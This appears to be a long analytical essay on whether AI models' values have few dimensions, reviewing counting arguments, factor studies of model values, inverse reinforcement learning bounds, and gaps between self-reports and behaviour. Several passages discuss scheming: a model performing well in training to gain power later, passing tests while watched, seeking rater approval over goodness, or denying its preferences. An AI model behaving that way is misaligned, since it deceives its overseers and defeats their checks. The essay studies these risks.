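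They also doubt that an AI has a separate slot for its goal that training could fill with anything. They think that saying an AI has a goal is a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. They borrow the example of a frog that snaps at flies and would snap just as readily at small black dots. There may be no fact about which of the two it is after. If they are right, the factor studies become more important, because a good summary of how models behave would also be a summary of their goals. But Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns will matter most in untested cases, which are the cases that worry people who accept the small-target argument.

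### Strict counting and hazy counting

Carlsmith's report, which Belrose and Pope were answering, distinguishes a strict counting argument for scheming (behaving well in training to gain power later) from a hazy one. The strict argument is that more possible schemers than non-schemers would do well in training, so training will probably produce a schemer. The hazy argument, which Carlsmith finds more convincing, is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

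The small-target argument has the same two versions. A proponent can claim that training is as likely to produce one goal as another, or only that nobody has explained why it would produce an acceptable one.

Belrose and Pope think their parody works against the hazy version too, since a network can also overfit in many ways. But researchers have the extra evidence needed to answer the hazy argument about overfitting, because they have tested huge numbers of networks on new examples and seen them succeed. Such tests can't rule out scheming, since a schemer would also do well on new examples if it thought someone was checking. So the hazy argument is still a reason to worry where evidence is missing. Carlsmith responds that evidence about the goals training favours is worth presenting directly, even if counting would be enough to worry someone who knew nothing about training.

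Some commenters under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defended a more careful method, which counts the settings of a network's parameters instead of the functions it could compute. A simple function needs only some of the parameters, and the rest can take any value. If the parameters are 100 on-off switches, a function that needs 20 of them leaves 80 free, so 2⁸⁰ settings produce it, while only 2⁴⁰ settings produce a function that needs 60. Simple functions are therefore more common among the possible settings, and counting this way correctly predicts that networks generalise.

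This fixes the counting argument, but it isn't obviously good news, because acceptable goals may not be simple. One commenter observed that "helpfulness" is only one of a very large number of possible goals, and that a schemer could have any of them, since any would give it a reason to perform well in training. The commenter also conceded that scheming takes extra computation, which makes it somewhat less likely, and that counting is very weak evidence about models that can't yet scheme.

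Another commenter asked what counting the possibilities adds once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also cited a video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). During training, the game's coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI player learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though a vast number of strange goals would still have fitted everything the player had seen.

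This is good evidence against the strict argument. But the fix also depended on the researchers knowing which two goals they had to tell apart.

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an advanced AI's preferences will match human ones, however developers train it. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, replies that this phrase makes sense only as a comparison between the sizes of two spaces, and likens the argument to the creationist claim that a working protein could never arise by chance. Evolution modifies existing proteins rather than building each one from scratch. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so it is fairly easy to get from one to the other. AI developers similarly start from human data and existing systems and change them step by step.

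Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, respond to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that most goals that could make an AI act friendly would have terrible results if pursued hard. They point out that most possible motives for bringing cookies to the office aren't generous either, yet nobody suspects a colleague of poisoning the cookies without specific evidence. They add that someone raised in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so what a mind learns from shapes its values in predictable ways.

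The cookie example is weak, because people have long experience with colleagues but no experience with AIs far more capable than themselves. Gyges's point is stronger, and the factor studies support it. If dozens of models differ mostly in a few ways, the models developers actually build probably occupy a small and orderly part of goal space. But that part can still contain bad goals. Gyges accepts that some values concerning humans are bad for humans, and that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how far a single step has taken them.

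### How many examples a learner needs

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* makes a different argument for optimism, based on how much human behaviour an AI would have to observe to learn human values. It claims that the amount would be hopelessly large if those values had a thousand dimensions and about 200 times smaller if they had ten.

The calculation uses a result from *inverse reinforcement learning*, a set of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from their behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of a driver who trades off many things, such as distance to other cars and choice of lane. They call these *features*, give each one a number between 0 and 1 at every moment, and assume that the driver wants to maximise a weighted sum of them. The learning algorithm is given the features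 but not the weights.

The learner can do well without ever discovering the weights. It watches *m* drives and works out the average total for each feature, with later moments counting for less. It then looks for a way of driving that produces nearly the same averages. If all the averages match, the weighted sum matches too, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner will very probably do almost as well as the driver if

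*m* ≥ 2*k* / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2*k*/δ)

Here *k* is the number of features, ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger shortfall. The discount factor γ controls how quickly later moments lose importance. At γ = 0.99, roughly the next hundred steps matter.

The *k* at the front appears because errors on different features add up. To keep the combined error below a fixed limit, the learner has to divide the error on each feature by the square root of *k*, which takes *k* times as many examples. The logarithm allows for the chance of an unusually large error on any one feature, and it grows slowly.

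With the post's choices of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The ratio is 177 in both rows, so "about 200" fairly describes what the formula implies. The post's further claim that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes 20 billion examples is much harder to defend.

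The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may be enough. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. With the post's settings, the formula would give about a billion demonstrations, but a few were enough to bring the learner close to the expert's performance. The learner needed even fewer when the researchers told it which features mattered, which supports the post's main idea.

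The post also treats ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10%. But ε is an absolute amount of reward, and at γ = 0.99 the total reward can reach 100. A tolerance of 10% of that maximum would be ε = 10, which would reduce the number of examples from 21 billion to about 2 million.

The 177-fold saving is also doubtful. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire prove a similar guarantee in which *k* appears only inside the logarithm, and they believe this part of their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the loss can't exceed the largest error on any single feature, and the learner doesn't need to keep the combined error small. Under this guarantee, going from 1,000 features to 10 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of only 1.8.

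So if the learner already has the right list of features, the list's length makes little difference. Both proofs assume that someone has supplied the list, which may be the hardest part. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features don't quite capture what the expert wants, the extra loss is at most proportional to the part left out, which is reassuring only when that part is minor. They also note that their method may not recover the expert's true reward function, so a learner could match a driver's behaviour on one road without having the driver's goal.

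The post cites better evidence than the formula. In the study *Alignment is Localized*, four components inside a model reproduced nearly the full effect of training on human preferences, although they accounted for only about 15% of the variance. The post also suggests a test of its idea. If human values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should improve quickly over the first 150 or so comparisons and slowly after that.

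### Why one direction is not a short description

The main reply under *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* is that the number of dimensions does not determine how long a description has to be. A model probably has only one direction, or very few, for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them by sending a single number. Similarly, a model may well have a single direction that measures how good or bad something is, but explaining what makes something good could still take a long description.

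Setting a model's position on five factors, each to within one part in a hundred, takes about 33 bits, or 33 yes-or-no choices that each halve the number of candidates. But those bits are useful only if the model has already learned what a factor such as "social responsibility" means. Another commenter estimated an upper limit on the size of that knowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes, or 64 billion bits, and contains a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it has learned. So describing goodness from scratch could take billions of bits, but not an unlimited number.

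A third commenter doubted the post's claim about evolution for a similar reason. Even if the brain's built-in rewards are simple, a person's values may not be, because they also come from a lifetime of detailed experience.

The best answer to the elephant objection is that, unlike an alien, a model already has many of the concepts it needs before developers train it to behave in a particular way. It has learned them from an enormous amount of human writing. The developers only have to pick out the right ones, which might take a few dozen bits.

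*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* offers some support for this. In its experiments, AI agents chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on people's judgements of those actions. Agents that represented the world more as humans do were better placed to learn values such as honesty and fairness safely. The agents worked in a simple setting, so the result doesn't show how a highly capable AI would choose its goals.

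If this answer is right, the small-target argument is correct that acceptable goals are a tiny share of all possible goals, but wrong that this makes them hard to pick out.

### Knowing a value and holding it

Having few dimensions makes it easier to pick out a value, whether or not it is the one people want. A model that has learned about kindness from human writing has also learned about cruelty, flattery and revenge. It needs these concepts to write a convincing villain, but understanding cruelty or honesty doesn't make a model cruel or honest.

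Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment is a small example. After a two-minute demonstration, their learner could imitate a driver who avoided collisions. With the same features and another two-minute demonstration, it could imitate one who tried to hit as many cars as possible.

Developers choose what to demonstrate and reward, and they wouldn't choose a goal like hitting cars. The more serious problem is a goal that looks almost the same as the intended one during training. Suppose developers want a model to be good, and they reward the replies that human raters prefer. "Be good" and "do what raters approve of" are both easy to express in concepts the model already has, and they lead to the same reply whenever the raters judge correctly. When the raters make a mistake, pursuing the second goal earns more reward.

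## The case that the studies see only coarse, well-covered values

Suppose every AI company tried to make its models good but trained them to seek approval instead. A researcher who gave these models the same questionnaire would find that they agreed on this point. Factor analysis picks up only differences between models, so approval-seeking would not appear among the factors. The researcher could correctly report a small number of factors even though every model had the wrong goal.

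People who accept the small-target argument can use examples like this to make a general objection, even if the factor studies were done well. An important value can fail to appear as a factor because all the models share it, nobody asked about it, it varies independently of everything else, or the study had too few models.

### Errors that every model shares

Principal component analysis and factor analysis both start by subtracting each column's average from the scores in that column. In the invented table of six models, the scores for adding warnings average 3, so model A's score of 4 becomes +1 and model F's score of 1 becomes −2. The rest of the analysis uses only these deviations. If the ideal score were 5, every model except D would warn too little, but the results would be the same because the analysis doesn't use an ideal score.

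Factors describe how far models are from each other, so they can't test the small-target argument's claim about how far models are from acceptable values. Similarly, if six arrows land close together, measuring only the gaps between them doesn't show whether they hit the target.

This weakens the optimists' claim that differences between companies' models show how training can go wrong, because those differences show only the errors on which companies differ. The companies all train on much the same web text, and most of them reward replies that human raters like. Any error these common practices cause will be in the average that the analysis discards.

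To see such errors, a researcher has to compare models with something other than models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares them with people. The researchers gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews people in dozens of countries. They asked each question with 625 background situations, which varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and the respondent's rank. They then converted each model's roughly 150,000 answers into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values, and did the same with the survey answers of about 95,000 people.

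The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, on a measure that combines the difference in average scores with the difference in spread. Most models were further than that from every country. About 91.9% of the squared gap between models and people came from the difference in average scores. Of 21 representative models, 11 also gave answers that varied less than those of any country's respondents.

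The 91.9% compares models with people, so each model could have moved away from people in its own direction. The individual profiles suggest that the shift is partly shared. Stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, is among the top three values for 11 of the 12 models that Zhang and colleagues list as closed-source, most of them large commercial systems. It is among the top three for only 4 of the 10 open models they list. The top three for people overall are universalism, power and conformity. A factor analysis of the closed models alone would subtract whatever emphasis on stimulation they share.

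The comparison with countries also makes the models look stranger than they are, because a country's score averages many people, and averages lie closer together than individuals do. The researchers report an average distance of 0.527 between humans. All 12 closed models are further than that from the human average, though Doubao 1.5 is only just further, at 0.536. Two small open models are closer.

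The study shows that models can share a large departure from human answers, which a factor analysis of the models would miss. It doesn't show that the departure is bad, because the average person may care more about power than anyone would want an AI to.

The study also can't show how many dimensions models' values have, because the researchers chose Schwartz's ten values in advance. Even the scores on those ten are rough. Five language models voted on which values each survey question measures, and all five linked the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity. Benevolence seems a much better fit, because in Schwartz's theory it concerns the welfare of people close to you.

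Tests of ability have a similar problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in models' test scores is largely a proxy for their size. If a researcher tested only models of the same size, there would be no differences in size for that factor to reflect, even though size would still affect each model's abilities just as much.

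### Questions nobody asked

A questionnaire can't reveal a dimension that none of its questions cover, and the omissions are unlikely to be random. Contreras wrote his statements around 12 kinds of behaviour, such as flattering users and refusing harmless requests. He took these kinds from research on behaviours already known to vary between models and to change with training. That is a sensible way to find factors, but it leaves out any value whose variation researchers have not yet noticed.

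Ye and colleagues avoided a fixed list of values by starting from models' own writing. But a value still has to appear in the writing they collect, and it can be dropped later, as 31 of their 123 values were.

Questionnaires made for people have different gaps, because their writers had no reason to cover things only a machine could do. The World Values Survey, for example, has no question about whether respondents would copy themselves onto another computer to avoid being switched off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that human scales may not capture non-human values.

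A study can leave out situations as well as values. In the same study, models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most with the background situation, while universalism and benevolence, the two most generous values, changed least, which is reassuring. But a questionnaire given in a single neutral setting would have missed the changes in the other values, and even 625 situations covered only four kinds of pressure.

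The form of a question matters too. Contreras asked models about the same 12 kinds of behaviour in two ways, with statements to rate and with short scenarios that offered four choices. The models' rankings on the two versions were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. So a study can include a value and still cover only one way of asking about it.

### A value that varies on its own

Suppose a questionnaire has 50 questions, one of which asks whether the model would accept an order to shut down. The models' answers to that question vary widely but are unrelated to their answers to the other 49.

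With standardised answers, each question contributes 1 to a total variance of 50. The shutdown question therefore accounts for 2% of the variance, and its eigenvalue is exactly 1, just too low for Kaiser's rule. It would usually lie on the flat part of a scree plot. Parallel analysis would usually drop it too, because that method compares each eigenvalue with the random eigenvalue of the same rank, and the random ones fall below 1 only well down the list. The shutdown question could be kept only if many other factors ranked above it. Factor analysis in the strict sense would treat a lone question's variation as noise.

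The researcher then drops questions that don't load strongly on any factor, including the shutdown question. A badly written question would be dropped for the same reason. Contreras removed 140 of his 240 statements for weak or divided loadings, and we can't tell from the loadings alone which were poor statements and which were good statements about something separate.

A researcher can detect such a value by asking several questions about it. Suppose five of the 50 questions concern shutdown, and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. Together they produce a factor with an eigenvalue of 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, which is 6.8% of the variance. Kaiser's rule would keep this factor, but with only 50 models it would be close to the cutoff in parallel analysis.

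The models are the same in both cases, and only the number of questions about shutdown has changed. So the number of factors depends partly on how many questions researchers write about each subject, and they tend to write more about subjects they already think important. Contreras handled this well for the behaviours on his list by writing 20 statements for each, but a value not on the list might get one relevant statement by accident, or none.

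### More ways to differ than models

Two points always lie on a line and three points always lie on a flat surface, however many dimensions the space has. In the same way, 25 models can differ from one another in at most 24 independent ways, no matter how many questions they answer. If models' values varied in a hundred independent ways, a study of 25 models would miss at least 76.

Contreras's main analysis used 15 sets of answers from each of his 25 models, which gives 375 rows, so the limit of 24 does not formally apply. But the extra rows only capture how a model's answers vary between runs. He weighted the rows so that each model counted once, and he also repeated the analysis with one average row per model, where the limit does apply. He found almost the same five factors. This is good evidence that random variation between runs did not create them, but it doesn't show what more models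 would have added.

The 693 test subjects in Ye and colleagues' study are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because they are 33 models each given 21 instructions. If each instruction shifts every model's scores in the same way, the models can differ in at most 32 independent ways and the instructions can add at most 20, for a total of at most 52. Interactions between models and instructions could add more, but 20 of the 52 come directly from the list of instructions.

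In practice the limit is even lower, because models from the same company resemble one another. Contreras tested this by leaving out each developer's models in turn. Most of his factors survived, but without OpenAI's four models, the verbosity factor's similarity to the original fell to 0.61, well below the 0.95 he counts as equivalent.

The same check would hide a rare but dangerous value. If one model in 25 were willing to deceive its developers, its row might be the only one in the table that stood out. A factor that depends on one row would vanish when the researcher left out that company's models, and the researcher would reasonably conclude that the factor was unstable.

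Adding models can reveal more dimensions only if the questions are broad enough. Zhang and colleagues tested 106 models, so data with one row per model could show at most 105 dimensions. But they condensed the answers to ten scores, so no analysis of those scores could find more than ten.

### What ten uncovered values do to the odds

In the optimists' example, training gets each of five factors right with probability 0.99 and so produces an acceptable model 95% of the time. Now suppose that there are also ten essential values that none of the factors cover, and that training gets each of these right with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance of an acceptable model becomes

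0.99⁵ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.1%. Even if training got the five factors right every time, the chance would still be about 0.1%. Under these assumptions, how well training handles the measured factors hardly matters.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and so is the ten. No study has measured either. The table shows how much depends on them.

| Uncovered values | Each right with probability 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
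|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 86% | 94% |
| 3 | 12% | 69% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 33% | 86% |

If training is as reliable for uncovered values as for the five factors, ten more values lower the chance of an acceptable model only from 95% to 86%. If training has a 50% chance of getting each uncovered value right, three are enough to make an acceptable model unlikely. Correlated errors would lower the chance less. If ten uncovered values all depended on one additional factor, which training had a 50% chance of getting right, the chance of an acceptable model would be 48%.

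The calculation also treats all ten values as essential, although mistakes on some would surely do less harm than mistakes on others. Even so, it shows that the factor studies would be reassuring only if they showed that training is reliable on the values they leave out, and the number of factors they found is no evidence about that.

### A representation with many dimensions

A broader instrument might find any values that short questionnaires miss. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that surveys with 6, 10 or 19 dimensions cover only a limited part of the values in language models. They built UniVaR, a tool that represents values with a much longer list of numbers.

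The researchers began with 87 values from five sources, including Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. They had language models write questions about each value, then removed the irrelevant ones, which left 4,296. They rephrased and translated the questions, collected answers from models in up to 25 languages, and translated all the answers back into English. They then trained a neural network to turn each set of answers into a list of numbers, so that the lists would be close together when the answers came from the same model in the same language and far apart otherwise.

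The researchers tested whether UniVaR could identify which of 127 combinations of model and language had produced each answer to new questions. It was right 20.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing and at most 4% for standard methods of representing the meaning of text. On questions that have little to do with values, such as requests for computer code, UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, so writing style probably explains little of its success.

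The answers grouped mainly by language. In one example, ChatGPT stressed free choice when asked about vaccination in English and social responsibility when asked in Chinese. A study that tests models only in English would miss this difference, which supports the complaint about coverage.

But UniVaR doesn't show that models' values have many dimensions. The researchers decided to use a long list of numbers before they saw any results, and the identification test doesn't require one. Seven yes-or-no features have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, which would be enough to tell all 127 apart. The researchers also compared UniVaR only with general text representations, so they didn't test whether a profile of ten Schwartz scores would do as well. Shortening UniVaR's list step by step until accuracy dropped would give a better idea of how many dimensions it needs.

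UniVaR doesn't remove the problem of shared errors either. The network learns to tell models and languages apart, and a value that is the same in all of them doesn't help with that, so training doesn't reward the network for representing it. A longer list can still record only differences between models, though it can record more of them.

### Thousands of labels

Researchers can also widen coverage by studying what people actually ask models instead of writing their own questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for judgement more than facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and name the values behind its replies. Human reviewers who checked the method judged the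 labels accurate 98.8% of the time.

The result was a catalogue of 3,307 values. The five most common were helpfulness, professionalism, transparency, clarity and thoroughness, which together made up nearly 24% of all occurrences. Three quarters of the values each occurred in less than 0.04% of conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have at most a one-in-three chance of including any particular one of them. The catalogue leaves out the rarest values, because the privacy procedure removed any label that came from only one or a few conversations.

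The catalogue confirms that questionnaires made for people leave a lot out. More than half of the values Claude expressed were practical or concerned with knowledge and reasoning, and few of the human frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined include values about knowledge and reasoning, such as "logical coherence". But every value in Schwartz's theory seemed to have an equivalent in the catalogue.

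Thousands of labels for Claude's values don't imply thousands of dimensions. A screen can mix nearly every colour from three numbers, yet paint companies sell thousands of named shades. The catalogue has separate entries for "personal autonomy", "team autonomy", "patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy". These could be four values, or one respect for people's choices that gets a different name in each setting.

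Many labels do depend on the topic. Claude showed "historical accuracy" when people asked about controversial events and "healthy boundaries" when they wanted relationship advice. We would expect this whether Claude applied a few general dispositions to many subjects or had a separate value for each subject.

To decide between these explanations, a researcher would need the same catalogue for many models. If models that showed more respect for patients' autonomy also showed more respect for learners' autonomy, one dimension might be enough for both. Huang and colleagues studied only Claude models, and 91% of the conversations were with one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

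They also sorted the 3,307 values into 266 groups, then 26, and finally five. It would be just as wrong to count these five groups as support for the other results of five, because they sorted the values by similarity of meaning, as in part of ValueLex's sorting.

### Unmeasured does not mean wrong

Optimists can accept all four blind spots and still reject the probability of 0.1%. A model's values can be right even if nobody has measured them. The blind spots are gaps in what the studies measure, and training covers far more than any questionnaire does. Subtracting the average also removes good values that the models share. All six models in the invented table refused to help poison a reservoir, and the analysis dropped that refusal just as it would have dropped a shared vice.

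The catalogue gives this reply some support. Questionnaires rarely ask about healthy boundaries in relationships or keeping humans in control of technology, yet Claude expressed both values when the subjects came up. Huang and colleagues did find undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", but most occurred only about 0.01% of the time. They seemed to come partly from users' attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. If the values that researchers hadn't thought to measure were as likely to be bad as good, the catalogue should contain many more bad ones.

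So 0.5 is probably much too low for the values that come up in ordinary conversation. But developers also get the most complaints about these values and have the most examples of them to train on. The catalogue contains little evidence about values that would matter only if an AI had far more power or freedom than a chatbot had in early 2025.

Tests and training may also have the same gaps, because the people who design them read much of the same research and worry about many of the same behaviours. A value that no researcher thought to ask about is therefore more likely than most to be one that no developer thought to train. This is a reason to expect less than 0.99 for uncovered values, but not as little as 0.5, because models also absorb a great deal from human writing that no developer deliberately taught them.

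Approval-seeking is harder for optimists to dismiss, because broader coverage alone would not reveal it. As long as raters liked thorough, professional and transparent replies, a catalogue would give the same labels to a model whose only goal was approval and a model whose goal was to help.

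## Whether expressed values predict what models do

Several of the factor studies rely on models' descriptions of themselves. If those descriptions have little to do with how the models behave, the number of factors in them is weak evidence about the ways the models' goals could go wrong, and neither supporters nor critics of the small-target argument can use it.

### Comparing self-descriptions with behaviour

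Earlier studies had found that models' answers to human personality questionnaires don't predict their behaviour well, possibly because human traits don't suit models. Contreras tested this explanation with items about things models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." He gave 240 statements and 60 short scenarios to 25 models from 17 developers. Each model answered each of the 300 items 30 times, always in a new conversation.

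He settled on five factors. Responsiveness covers adapting to the user, and deference covers staying within the request and withholding judgement. Guardedness covers refusing doubtful requests, boldness covers original and opinionated answers, and verbosity covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help. The factors were very stable between the first 15 runs and the last 15. The congruence of each factor's loadings was at least 0.957, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

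To sample behaviour, Contreras then wrote 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, and sent each one to every model five times, which gave 2,500 replies. One was a request for restaurant recommendations, worded so that the model could be opinionated or not. Three language models rated all the replies on the five factors, and none of them judged models from its own company. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, about 12 per model.

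| Factor | Correlation of self-report with people's ratings | Correlation of people's ratings with model judges' |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and model judges agree moderately well about how the models behave, so there are real differences in behavior. The models' self-descriptions reflect little of these differences. Their correlation with behavior is 0.09, which corresponds to less than 1% of the variance.

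The result for guardedness should worry safety researchers most, because guardedness involves caution and observers agree most about how guarded a model is. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly less guarded than the average model in its self-description, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost two standard deviations less guarded than average in its self-description, but people rated it slightly above average.

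Verbosity is a partial exception, but models' self-rated wordiness correlated only weakly with the number of words they wrote (0.12). If the self-reports track anything, it is how much unrequested material people notice in a reply.

### Reliable but not valid

Psychologists call a measure *reliable* if it gives consistent results and *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A driver who calls himself careful will probably say so again next month, and answer twenty questions about careful driving consistently, even if he drives carelessly. Contreras's questionnaire passes the usual tests of reliability, but four of its five factors fail the test of validity. He suggests that training gives models a coherent way of describing themselves as good assistants without making their behaviour match.

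Measured reliability also depends on which test is repeated and whether its wording changes. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Mistral-7B answered every item the same way ten times in a row, but it kept only 20.51% of its answers after minor changes to the prompts. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, but it never changed its choice in 1,613 two-option dilemmas. Contreras repeated identical prompts and did no controlled test of rewording, so the high reliability he found may not hold when prompts are reworded.

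Noise in the human ratings could also hide a real connection. If two measures contain unrelated random errors, the highest correlation a researcher can expect between them is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

People's ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at only about 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that limit. For guardedness, the limit is about 0.78, but the observed correlation is negative. Correcting for noise in both measures still leaves the four weak correlations between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise doesn't explain why they are weak.

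### What 25 models cannot establish

With 25 models, each correlation is uncertain. The 95% interval for the verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so the one apparent success could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that a researcher would need about 50 models to have an 80% chance of confirming a true correlation of 0.40. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so the effective sample size is smaller than 25.

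The failures to predict behavior are uncertain too. The interval for responsiveness reaches 0.46, so the responsiveness that models express may partly predict how responsive they are. The evidence of failure is stronger for the average, whose interval ends at 0.18, and for guardedness, whose interval ends at 0.16.

The format of the questions may also be part of the problem. Models might answer surveys in a way that has little influence on how they behave in ordinary conversation. The statements and the scenarios ranked the models in unrelated orders, so they can't both closely predict the same behaviour.

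Contreras found another problem that affects many studies of model values. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for the length and formatting of the replies did not remove the link between self-reports and model judges' ratings. A researcher using only model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The difference between the two correlations was only just significant in one test (p = 0.042), so it needs to be replicated. If it is, it adds to the doubt about Ye and colleagues' factors, which also depend on a language model's scores.

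### Stated values and chosen actions

Verbosity and boldness are closer to style than to values, but several studies suggest that models don't report their values accurately either. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between *stated preferences* and *revealed preferences*. A model's stated preferences are the principles it gives in answer to general questions, and its revealed preferences are those that show up in its decisions in detailed scenarios.

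*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compares six models' stated values with the actions they favour and finds that the two match poorly. The size of the mismatch depends on the value, the culture and the social topic. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) lists other studies with similar results, including one by Rozen and colleagues in which the coherence of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

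*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only limited agreement between endorsed values and decisions, both in ten models and in 47 human participants. Since people have this gap too, it doesn't show that a model has no values, just as breaking a diet doesn't show that someone doesn't care about their health. But the gap does make asking a model about its values a poor way to predict which one it will act on when two conflict.

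In these studies, an "action" is a written choice about a situation the researchers described. For example, a model might choose the honest option in a story about an accountant without doing any accounting itself.

### Choices that fit a utility function

Self-reports can describe a model's preferences only if it has stable ones. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found evidence that models do have some. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because some models favour whichever option comes first.

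The researchers then tried to summarise all of a model's choices with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model wants it. They allowed for inconsistency by giving each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

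The fit improved as models grew. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the larger models' activations, which suggests that the ranking isn't just the researchers' summary of the models' answers.

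Direct questions could miss some of these preferences. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference when asked directly. The exact ratio calls for caution because it comes from a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so a modest difference in utility becomes a large ratio. But if the direction is right, a questionnaire about equality would have given the wrong impression of the model's preferences.

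Two further results concern values that could matter in a catastrophe. Larger models placed less value on outcomes that would give them coercive power, which is reassuring. They were also more averse to futures in which someone had reversed their strong preferences. Both results come from choices between sentences, and Mazeika and colleagues point out that the second doesn't show present models resisting such changes.

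The paper came closest to testing conduct with a set of open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. So the utilities do carry over to a different kind of question, but the models named another option nearly 40% of the time, even without the pressures of a real situation.

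The study doesn't show that values have few dimensions either. A coherent ranking of 500 outcomes could reflect three values or three hundred. Its finding that larger models have more similar utilities does make the problem of shared errors more serious. Mazeika and colleagues think overlapping training data is the likely cause. If models are converging, a factor study of the largest ones will have fewer differences to analyse, and it will remove whatever they converge on when it subtracts the average.

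### Seven versions of the same choice

A researcher can often fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that a good fit is enough. They tested whether a model's preferences carry over when one feature of an outcome changes.

The researchers took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best. A ladder about debt, for example, might range from a crushing debt to a trivial one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and 100 remained after human validators reviewed them and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement. They then compared each version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a statement when it improves.

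Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences had no reversal. When the models saw two versions of the same statement side by side, however, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The reversals appeared only when the models compared each version with something else.

This result is less damning than it looks, because a sequence fails if even one of its six steps dips slightly. If dips occurred independently, having 59.5% of sequences without a dip would mean that only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. Ajayi and colleagues also report that rising curves fit the data well, and that a statement's position on the ladder helped predict choices the researchers had held back. The models seem to have real but somewhat noisy preferences.

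The strict score is also flawed as a measure of coherence because a flat sequence passes it, so a model that ignored the changes and always made the same choice would score 100%. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but it also had the smallest share of sequences with a clear upward trend, 58.0%, and its average curve was notably flat. A flat sequence can be sensible, since even a trivial debt may be worse than the alternative, but it gives little evidence that the model is weighing the improvement.

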